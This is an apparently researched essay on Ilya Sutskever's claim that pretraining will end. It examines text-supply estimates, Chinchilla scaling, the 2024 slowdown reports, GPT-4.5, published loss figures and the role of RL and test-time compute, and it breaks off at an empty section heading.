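# Ilya Sutskever on the end of pretraining, and whether test-time compute is its successor

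## What did Sutskever say would end, and does his reason hold?

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who cofounded OpenAI, was its chief scientist, and left in 2024 to start his own laboratory, Safe Superintelligence Inc. He earlier worked on the image-recognition network AlexNet and the GPT language models, and the US National Academy of Sciences gave him an award for such work in May 2026, according to CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. In December 2024 he said at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, that pretraining would end, though he credited it with all the progress the field was then seeing.

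Pretraining is the first and broadest phase of training a large language model. The model processes a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The result is called the base model. The standard measure of a base model is its loss, the average error in its predictions. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. Loss falls in a regular way, known as a scaling law, as developers increase the model's size (its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts), the dataset, and the compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes).

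Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model tries tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Laboratories use RL to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o1, released three months before Sutskever's talk, was the first to become widely known. Writing a long chain of thought takes extra computation for every answer. This computation is called test-time compute, or inference-time compute in Sutskever's talk.

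### The talk of 13 December 2024

Sutskever discussed the end of pretraining in a talk at NeurIPS 2024, where "Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks", his 2014 paper with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, received one of two Test of Time awards (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*). He showed slides from his original talk and summarized the paper as a model that predicts the next token, a large neural network and a large dataset. He had concluded in the original talk that a very big network trained on a very big dataset was bound to succeed, and he now called this arguably the beginning of the scaling hypothesis. He then discussed GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws, which he called the age of pretraining, before turning to the end of that age.

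"Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," Sutskever said. He argued that compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters of chips, but data does not, "because we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI because it was created once and the field is now using it. The Verge's *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change* and the captions of the recording reproduced in CSDN's *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲* both give his next line as "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more". He immediately added that the existing data would "still let us go quite far".

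Sutskever gave no date for the end of pretraining. By his account, data had already peaked when he spoke, but the end of pretraining was still to come, and "quite far" could mean two years or ten. No large pretraining run in 2025 or 2026 could therefore refute him. He based his argument on the supply of data and did not use the previous month's press reports of disappointing results at the leading laboratories as evidence.

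Sutskever spoke briefly about what would follow pretraining, and mostly reported other people's guesses. He said he had no need to speculate because so many others were doing so, and then listed agents, synthetic data (text that models generate for use in training) and inference-time (or test-time) compute, with o1 as a vivid recent example of the last. He said that working out what synthetic data even means is a big challenge. He called all three "very good things to do" but did not rank them, so he did not name test-time compute as the successor to pretraining.

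Sutskever's only argument of his own about the future came from biology. He showed a chart of mammals' brain mass against their body mass, on logarithmic axes. A straight line on such a chart represents a power law, in which brain mass is proportional to body mass raised to an exponent equal to the line's slope. Most mammals, including non-human primates, fall along one line. The hominids, humans' close relatives such as Neanderthals and *Homo habilis*, fall along a steeper one, so the same percentage increase in body mass goes with a larger percentage increase in brain mass. The scaling laws of language models are power laws too, and Sutskever's point was that a different exponent is possible. He said that what the field has scaled so far is only "the first thing that we figured out how to scale". *An observation on self-play*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets the slide the same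 way and notes that he used a very similar one in 2017 to argue for training agents by having them compete with one another. The chart shows that evolution produced a second slope at least once. That is loose evidence that AI could have one too, and it leaves open whether agents, synthetic data or test-time compute does.

### How much text a larger run needs

Growing compute and static data make a problem only if larger runs need more data. In 2020 it looked as if they needed little more. The scaling law that Jared Kaplan and others published that year implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned this. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results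 to the formula

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text completely. The other two terms are the penalties for a model that is too small and for a dataset that is too small. The two fitted exponents came out nearly equal, so the cheapest way to lower the loss is to grow N and D in about equal proportion. To test the result they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the older Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher 60.0%.

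The Chinchilla rule is usually shortened to about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the compute for N parameters and D tokens is C ≈ 6ND. Substituting D/20 for N gives C ≈ 0.3D², or D ≈ √(C/0.3). The text a run needs therefore grows with the square root of its compute, so 100 times the compute needs 10 times the text. Under the 2020 law, it would have needed only a little more than three times as much, so most of the strength of Sutskever's argument comes from the 2022 correction.

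| Training compute (operations) | Parameters under the rule | Tokens under the rule | Tokens at ten times the rule's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 183 trillion |
| 10²⁸ | 9.1 trillion | 183 trillion | 577 trillion |

Hoffmann and colleagues project slightly higher figures: 21.2 trillion tokens at 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations and 216 trillion at 1.3 × 10²⁸. Both sets of figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. They also noticed a bend in their curve at high compute, which would mean smaller models trained on still more text.

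### How much text there is

The standard estimate of data supply comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues start with the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and use figures of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimate a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They estimate that about 130 trillion of these are in Common Crawl, the public archive from which most open training sets derive. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) separately estimates that Common Crawl holds 100 trillion tokens or more, but cautions that the raw archive is full of junk and duplicates.

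To estimate how much text is usable, the Epoch group adjusts the raw total twice. They judge that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is worth training on, then multiply that amount by up to five because a model can train on the same text more than once. The group's web summary, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, gives the result as about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A chart in the paper puts it nearer 400 trillion. The total already includes repetition, so adding it again would count it twice. The distinct usable text is 10% to 40% of 510 trillion tokens, or roughly 50 to 200 trillion.

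A run of 10²⁶ operations under the Chinchilla rule therefore needs about 6% of the stock, and a run of 10²⁸ needs about 60%. By the same formula, 300 trillion tokens are enough for about 3 × 10²⁸ operations (Epoch's figure, from the larger stock, is 5 × 10²⁸). The ends of the interval give 3 × 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁹. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays company statements that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including RL. A commenter there pointed out that "most" means the largest models could have used more.

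Public text had not run out when Sutskever spoke. The largest training sets with published sizes were then around 10 to 15 trillion tokens. But his premise about growth is sound. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Under the Chinchilla rule, fourfold compute requires twice as many tokens, so the tokens needed would double each year and soon exceed the available text. Villalobos and colleagues expect a single training run to use the whole effective stock of public text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

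### What moves the limit

Developers will reach the limit sooner if they overtrain, which means training a model on more text than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter advises. That ratio is optimal only for the lowest loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Developers must also pay to run the model afterwards, and they commonly overtrain small models because these are cheaper to run. Among Meta's Llama 3 models, the one with 70 billion parameters was trained at about ten times the rule's ratio and the one with 8 billion at close to a hundred times. At ten times the ratio, shown in the last column of the table, a run of 10²⁸ operations would need almost twice the estimated stock of text. Epoch AI projects that developers will have used the whole stock by 2028, or by 2027 if they overtrain fivefold and 2025 if they overtrain a hundredfold. Test-time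 compute also uses up the text sooner, because the more tokens a model writes per answer, the more a developer saves by making it small and overtraining it.

A developer short of text can also enlarge the model while keeping the dataset the same size. As the model grows, the term A/Nᵅ in the Chinchilla formula shrinks towards zero while B/Dᵝ stays constant, so the loss approaches a floor of E + B/Dᵝ. Epoch AI calculates that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could provide gains equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before they level off.

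The fossil-fuel comparison is a little misleading because it suggests that the supply of text is fixed and uniform. In 2022 the Epoch group counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to exhaust it by 2024. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages can outperform curated books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that models tolerate repetition, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Oil reserves also grow when drilling improves, so the comparison may be better than it looks. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much training gains from better text. They paired each year's published model recipe with each year's public corpus, from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better corpora made training 12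 times more compute-efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, so the ratio may well be different at the frontier.

Repetition has the firmest evidence behind it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models on repeated text. One with 8.7 billion parameters that went four times through 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a twin that saw 178 billion distinct tokens once. They summarise the decay in value as

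D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of repetitions after the first pass and D′ the equivalent amount of fresh text. Four passes come out as worth 3.7 times the original text and sixteen passes about 10.5 times. No number of passes can be worth more than 16. Mixing in Python code stretched the supply about twofold, even on tests of ordinary language.

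Later measurements found less value in repeated text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared each training run on repeated text with measured runs on fresh text, using models of up to 361 million parameters. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes at the Chinchilla ratio, and after about ten in heavily overtrained models. Past a certain point, more compute made the loss worse, however they divided it between model size and passes. With half a billion distinct tokens, the best predicted run had 164 million parameters and made 5.3 passes. The 2023 formula cannot reproduce this worsening, because it assumes that extra passes at worst have no effect.

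Chai and Xiong held one training recipe constant throughout, so their result does not establish a hard ceiling on what a fixed body of text can yield. Kim and colleagues found the same reversal with a standard recipe and 200 million tokens, then removed it by raising the weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and so discourages memorisation, to about 30 times the customary setting. Loss then fell steadily with model size towards a limit, and averaging the predictions of several independently trained models lowered that limit. The standard recipe, which already repeated text, would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match the combined methods. Training one small model to imitate eight kept most of the gain from averaging. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage persists with more data, but 200 million tokens is about a millionth of the stock in question. Changing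 the kind of model may also help. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in steps, gain more from repeated text than ordinary next-token models.

Developers could also train models on text that models generate. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or some 36 trillion a year, so volume is no obstacle, but quality may be. Villalobos and colleagues found the evidence mixed in 2024. Models trained repeatedly on model output can drift towards uniform, unrealistic text, but synthetic data had worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answer. It was unclear whether it would help as much with ordinary prose. They also calculated that having people write new text instead would take 10 million people typing all day for a year to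 produce 70 trillion words, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social platforms might hold another two quadrillion tokens, but privacy law is an obstacle to using them, and they estimated that even this text would delay the limit by only about a year and a half.

If demand for text doubles every year, each doubling of the usable stock delays the shortage by one year, and the fivefold gain that Kim and colleagues measured would delay it by a little over two, if it held at full scale. Delays that short make Sutskever's reason hard to escape. Developers cannot keep scaling up models and the supply of fresh human text together for many more years. If "pre-training as we know it" means that recipe, his claim holds, and the end will most likely come in the late 2020s or early 2030s. But having only one internet does not mean that base models must stop improving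 once the fresh text is gone. Filtering, repetition, heavier regularisation and training larger models on the same text are all still pretraining, and each lowers the loss without new text.

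## Did gains from pretraining slow down, as reported in 2024?

A month before the NeurIPS talk, Sutskever told the news agency Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. This was a stronger claim than his NeurIPS argument, which rested on the supply of text, a quantity anyone can estimate. It concerned results inside the laboratories, which outsiders could not then check. Two other press accounts of trouble at the same companies appeared around the same time.

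### Three reports in five days

The Information, a technology news site, published the first report of a slowdown on 9 November 2024. It cited OpenAI employees, some of whom had tested Orion, the model OpenAI was building to follow GPT-4. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), the testers found Orion better than OpenAI's existing models, but the improvement was smaller than that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Orion might not be reliably better at coding. Dataconomy also relayed that Orion had matched GPT-4 after only 20% of its training.

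Reuters followed on 11 November with *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), which cited three unnamed sources for delays and disappointing results at major laboratories trying to outdo GPT-4. Hu and Tong also spoke to a dozen scientists, researchers and investors, but about the promise of the techniques behind o1, so those interviews are not evidence of a slowdown. Sutskever was the only person they named in support of a plateau, and the word "plateaued" comes from their paraphrase. They quoted him as saying "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again". He knew OpenAI's methods well, but he had left that year, and his new company was working on an alternative to scaling up pretraining.

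In Bloomberg's story of 13 November, which NDTV republished, two people said that OpenAI's Orion model had missed the company's targets and was a smaller step up than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. Three people said that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Two described difficulties with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, and one of them said it beat the older Opus, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost. Google replied that it was pleased with Gemini's progress.

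The explanations in these accounts overlap. Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a shortage of code to train on, and its reporters added that a modest improvement might not justify the cost of building and running a larger model. Hu and Tong also mentioned exhausted data, as well as power shortages and hardware failures. Hardware failures become more likely as a run uses more chips. A run can take months, and its developers may not know how good the model is until the end.

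Several people at three companies made the same complaint, which is decent evidence that managers were disappointed but poor evidence about the cause. The same employees may have spoken to more than one outlet, and they were comparing Orion with OpenAI's hopes for it, which nobody published. OpenAI also had not finished Orion's post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes learning from human feedback. None of the three accounts included a loss figure, so none could show whether a scaling law had failed.

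### Diminishing returns are part of the law

People used "slowdown" that month for at least three claims. Some meant that the scaling law had broken: a larger run had ended with a higher loss than the law predicted. Others meant only that each further gain required more compute, as the law itself predicts. Still others meant that users would notice less difference between one model and the next, which depends a good deal on what they were using before.

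The rising cost of further gains was never in doubt. In the 2020 estimate by Kaplan and others, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11%, at ten times the price. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Bloomberg cited a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the cost of training a leading model would rise from $100 million to $100 billion within years. If that thousandfold increase all went on compute at constant prices, it would cut the loss by 29%. The 2022 formula predicts even smaller gains at very large amounts of compute, because it includes a minimum loss that no amount of compute can reduce.

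This arithmetic makes the comparison by The Information's sources much less alarming. OpenAI's developers treated each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold increase in compute, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 80 times GPT-3. They put Orion at only ten times GPT-4. Under the 2020 law, the earlier jump should have cut the loss by about 20% and the later one by 11%, so the smaller improvement employees saw is roughly what the law predicts. The report that Orion matched GPT-4 after 20% of its training is also ambiguous. A fifth of Orion's run would have used about twice GPT-4's compute, so matching GPT-4 at that point fits the law alone, although two years of better methods should have got it there sooner.

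The public replies mostly addressed claims other than the reported slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall" on X that week, without giving evidence or mentioning pretraining. OpenAI had just released o1, so he could have believed this however Orion had performed. Amodei was more careful, saying of scaling laws in podcast remarks that Willison (2024) excerpted from the Bloomberg story: "They're not laws of the universe. They're empirical regularities." He would bet on them continuing but was not certain, and he named running out of data among the things that could stop progress.

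Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued since 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", took the reports as confirmation. He expected a lasting limit because he thought larger models would keep making things up and reasoning unreliably. He could be right even if a scaling law held perfectly, because scaling laws predict a model's loss, and his claim was about what models with low loss can do. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician whom Bloomberg interviewed, expected models to keep improving but thought the recent pace "just wasn't sustainable".

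### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It had originally intended the model to be GPT-5, two former employees told Fortune (2025). Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", in a tweet quoted in *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. The company's own announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), compared it with GPT-4o, the model most customers were then using, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

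| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row, and by a wide margin on factual knowledge, where a larger base model ought to help. But o3-mini was far better at mathematics and cost about a fiftieth as much, according to the blogger tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. GPT-4.5 also cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token. Within two months, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API.

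That was a commercial disappointment, and users did notice less improvement. tmychow tried to test the separate question of whether pretraining had underdelivered. Meta had released eight Llama 3 text models within eight months, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so they differed mainly in pretraining compute. tmychow fitted a line from compute to benchmark scores, extended it to GPT-4.5, and found the model on the line or slightly above it. On this account, GPT-4.5 looked weak mostly because better models had come out in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The test is rough because OpenAI has not published the compute for either model. A commenter also pointed out that post-training had improved in the meantime, which would raise GPT-4.5's scores independently of pretraining.

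OpenAI's developers discussed the GPT-4.5 training run in a recorded conversation, which Lockwood transcribed and annotated in *GPT 4.5*. They said that the test loss had remained predictable. This is the most direct evidence that the scaling law had not broken, though it comes from the people who built the model. They also confirmed much of what the press had reported about causes. For some kinds of data they were now "much more data bound", whereas earlier models had been limited by compute. No single cluster of chips was large enough, so they had to train across several, and faults were so frequent that one developer listed better fault tolerance as the first requirement for the next tenfold increase. Lockwood called GPT-4.5 a nail in the coffin for scaling laws, but his evidence is the model's price and indifferent reception, neither of which shows whether the loss fell as predicted.

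### The larger runs that did not follow

Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, and its next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. A source told Bloomberg that 3.5 Opus offered too little for its size, which was a complaint about value for money. There are no published results for the model that could confirm or refute the source's claim.

OpenAI made a similar calculation with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was probably the first in the series to use less training compute than its predecessor. Until then, developers had typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, a model that cost $200 million to pretrain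 and $2 million to post-train could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold figure is rough and varies by benchmark. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, experimental compute and training tasks to do so, with competitors close behind.

This shift could happen even if pretraining still worked, as long as additional spending on it improved models less than the same spending elsewhere. The shift also left the case for a plateau largely untested, because few developers were doing training runs large enough to test it. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

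Google made the clearest public claim against a slowdown. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, Sutskever's co-author on the 2014 paper and by then a research leader at Google DeepMind, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training. He described the gain in pretraining since Gemini 2.5 as a drastic jump, as large as any his team had seen, with "no walls in sight". But he was an executive praising a new product, and he gave no figures for loss or compute. The improvement could as easily have come from better data and methods as from a larger run. Still, Gemini was one of the three model families in Bloomberg's story about disappointing results, and a year later its developers were reporting a large gain.

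### Why fast progress does not settle it

AI systems improved quickly after 2024, faster than most people had predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Progress also exceeded Todd's own numerical forecast, made in 2025, of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. He says that the four drivers he identified in 2025 (pretraining, RL, test-time compute and the software that lets models act as agents) have all kept working so far.

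The forecasts cannot show that pretraining was one of them, because a finished model's score combines the contributions of all four, and three could make up for a fourth that had stalled. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its composite index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, so overall progress was speeding up while the press was reporting that pretraining had slowed.

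Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show the separation. Both companies released their models' pretraining losses, and Anthropic scored the finished models on its internal version of the Epoch index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reproduces the numbers. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all have a loss of 0.279, yet their index scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, and scores of 127, 142.5 and 149. Practically all the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 must therefore have come from outside pretraining. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than those three models, 0.876, but scores only 137.

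It is harder to say how much of the whole field's progress came from outside pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models whose weights are public. Among those with equally good base models, capability still rose about half as fast as at the frontier of open models (95% interval 35% to 75%), which leaves roughly half of the frontier's progress to better base models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

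### What the losses show

Loss is the relevant measure of gains from pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on the company's private code, which the models had not seen in training. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, then averaging over the text. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.73 to about 48%.

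| OpenAI model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic model | Loss on Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Claude 1 (March 2023) | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 0.295 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.279 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.250 |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.732 | Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.225 |

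The scales differ, so losses can be compared only within a column. At OpenAI, loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by about 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. On this measure, Bloomberg's anonymous sources were right that Orion was the smaller step. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's record. In that fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The loss of Anthropic's released models did not improve between June 2024 and February 2025, the period in which Claude 3.5 Opus failed to appear. Counting unreleased models, the company's lowest loss fell by 0.025 from April to November 2026.

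Base models therefore did improve slowly from 2023 to 2025, at least at these two companies, but they had not reached a plateau, because the steepest falls on record came afterward. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for OpenAI's pattern: the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, on chips it had been unable to use fully. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat, not as established fact. It fits the trouble with faults and clusters that the GPT-4.5 team described. If it is right, the slowdown was largely a failure of execution.

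Raschka takes the same chart as proof that pretraining never plateaued, but would like to see it plotted against training compute. Without that axis, the chart can't show whether the loss fell because the runs grew or because the methods improved. Kaplan gives a partial answer for Anthropic, where many 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, stayed under 10²⁶ operations. That ceiling is less than half of tmychow's estimate for GPT-4.5. Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, but he gives no percentage, and his conclusion covers RL as well as pretraining. He thinks a developer might even stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, though it would still need vast compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

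As Kaplan also points out, loss is an imperfect measure, because choices such as how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of a run can change it without affecting the final product. But these choices are unlikely to explain falls of this size at two companies in the same year. Sutskever's statement to Reuters fairly described what laboratories were getting from larger runs in late 2024, but it was a poor forecast if he meant that base models would stop improving. If he meant only that adding compute and data to existing training methods was no longer worth the money, Anthropic's experience is closer to supporting him than refuting him, because its base models improved in 2026 mostly without very large runs.

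## Do reasoning models replace larger pretraining or build on it?

Nearly all the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning (RL) and test-time compute. If developers can keep getting such gains without a better base model, a shortage of text will matter much less than Sutskever's argument implies. But they will still need better base models if RL soon reaches the limit of what a given base model can do.

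### Two ways to spend test-time compute

A developer can have a model attempt the same problem many times and then choose among its answers. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 10%, the probability of getting at least one correct answer in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

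Someone or something must then pick out the correct answer. A program that recognises correct answers, for instance by running tests on computer code, gets the full 88%. A majority vote can do much worse. Suppose the right answer comes up in 10% of attempts and one wrong answer in 15%, with the rest scattered over many others. The wrong answer will probably win the vote, and more attempts make that more likely. After o1's release, Noam Brown, who worked on it, explained in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview (*Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*) which problems benefit from extra time. More time helps with a Sudoku puzzle, which is hard to solve but easy to check, but it doesn't help someone name the capital of Bhutan if they don't already know it.

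The alternative is to let the model write one much longer chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. RL teaches it to do this productively. In a common form of RL, the model makes a group of complete attempts, called rollouts, at each problem, and a program scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training subtracts the group's average from each score. If 2 rollouts out of 16 are correct, the average is 0.125, so each correct rollout counts as +0.875 and each wrong one as −0.125. Training makes the tokens in the correct rollouts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. RL of this kind therefore works only on problems the model can already solve sometimes.

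The score does not depend on length, but rollouts in which the model catches its own mistakes are presumably correct more often, so training reinforces them. Brown said his team had discussed how to build backtracking into the model, then saw it emerge almost by itself once they let the model write for longer. According to *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, o1 searches within its chain of thought, without an explicit search algorithm.

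### The results for o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. One plotted accuracy against RL compute and the other against test-time compute. On both, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line against a logarithmic compute axis, so each equal gain required multiplying compute by about the same factor. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but the philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimates that each covers a hundredfold increase, over which test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80% and RL compute from about 33% to 66%.

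On the 2024 exam, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Selection also mattered at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points when OpenAI's system chose which of its many candidate programs to submit, compared with an average of 156 for random choice. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, which shows that the model could write gold-medal programs that the system could not reliably select.

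Those AIME scores are now out of date. Within months o3-mini scored 87% on the same exam, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the 2025 exam in a single attempt, which is higher than o1 scored on the earlier exam with a thousand attempts.

### Why laboratories turned to it

In a November 2024 Reuters story, Hu and Tong presented the techniques behind o1 as the labs' way around disappointing results from pretraining. Ord agrees that RL kept scaling going after pretraining had stalled. Brown has emphasised an older trade-off between training and search in game-playing programs, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spoke that autumn of a "second scaling law" for test-time compute. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL mostly draws out what the base model could already do.

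The games research is much older than the slowdown. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, took about 30 seconds per move, and Brown says it was noticeably worse than top humans if it had to move instantly. Brown, who had worked on poker, told a conference in October 2024 that letting a bot think for 20 seconds during a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

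In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade between training and test-time compute more systematically. Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The models used AlphaZero, a method that learns by self-play and searches a tree of possible continuations before each move. Jones then varied the size of that tree from 1 to 512 positions. On a 9×9 board, a model trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute to play equally well. The poker figure is much larger, but Brown reported search in seconds, not operations, so the two rates are not comparable. Both games also have definite winners, which many uses of language lack.

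Huang's phrase fits the shape of o1's curve, but one curve without numbers on its axis is weak evidence for a law. He also linked it to strong demand for Nvidia's newest chips. Nvidia sells chips for both training and running models, so it profits if customers believe in a second kind of scaling, whatever happens to the first.

Work on o1's methods began well before the reports of trouble. Hunter Lightman, another member of the o1 team, had spent most of two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and in 2023 he published a paper with Sutskever and others on checking reasoning step by step. Brown joined with the idea of bringing the games approach to language models, but he also presented o1 as an answer to worries that pretraining was becoming too expensive and running short of data. The press account is about why laboratories put so much money into test-time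 compute when they did, while the games account is about why more search gives better answers. Both can be true, because expensive pretraining can make an old method more attractive without changing how it works.

### Trading model size for longer answers

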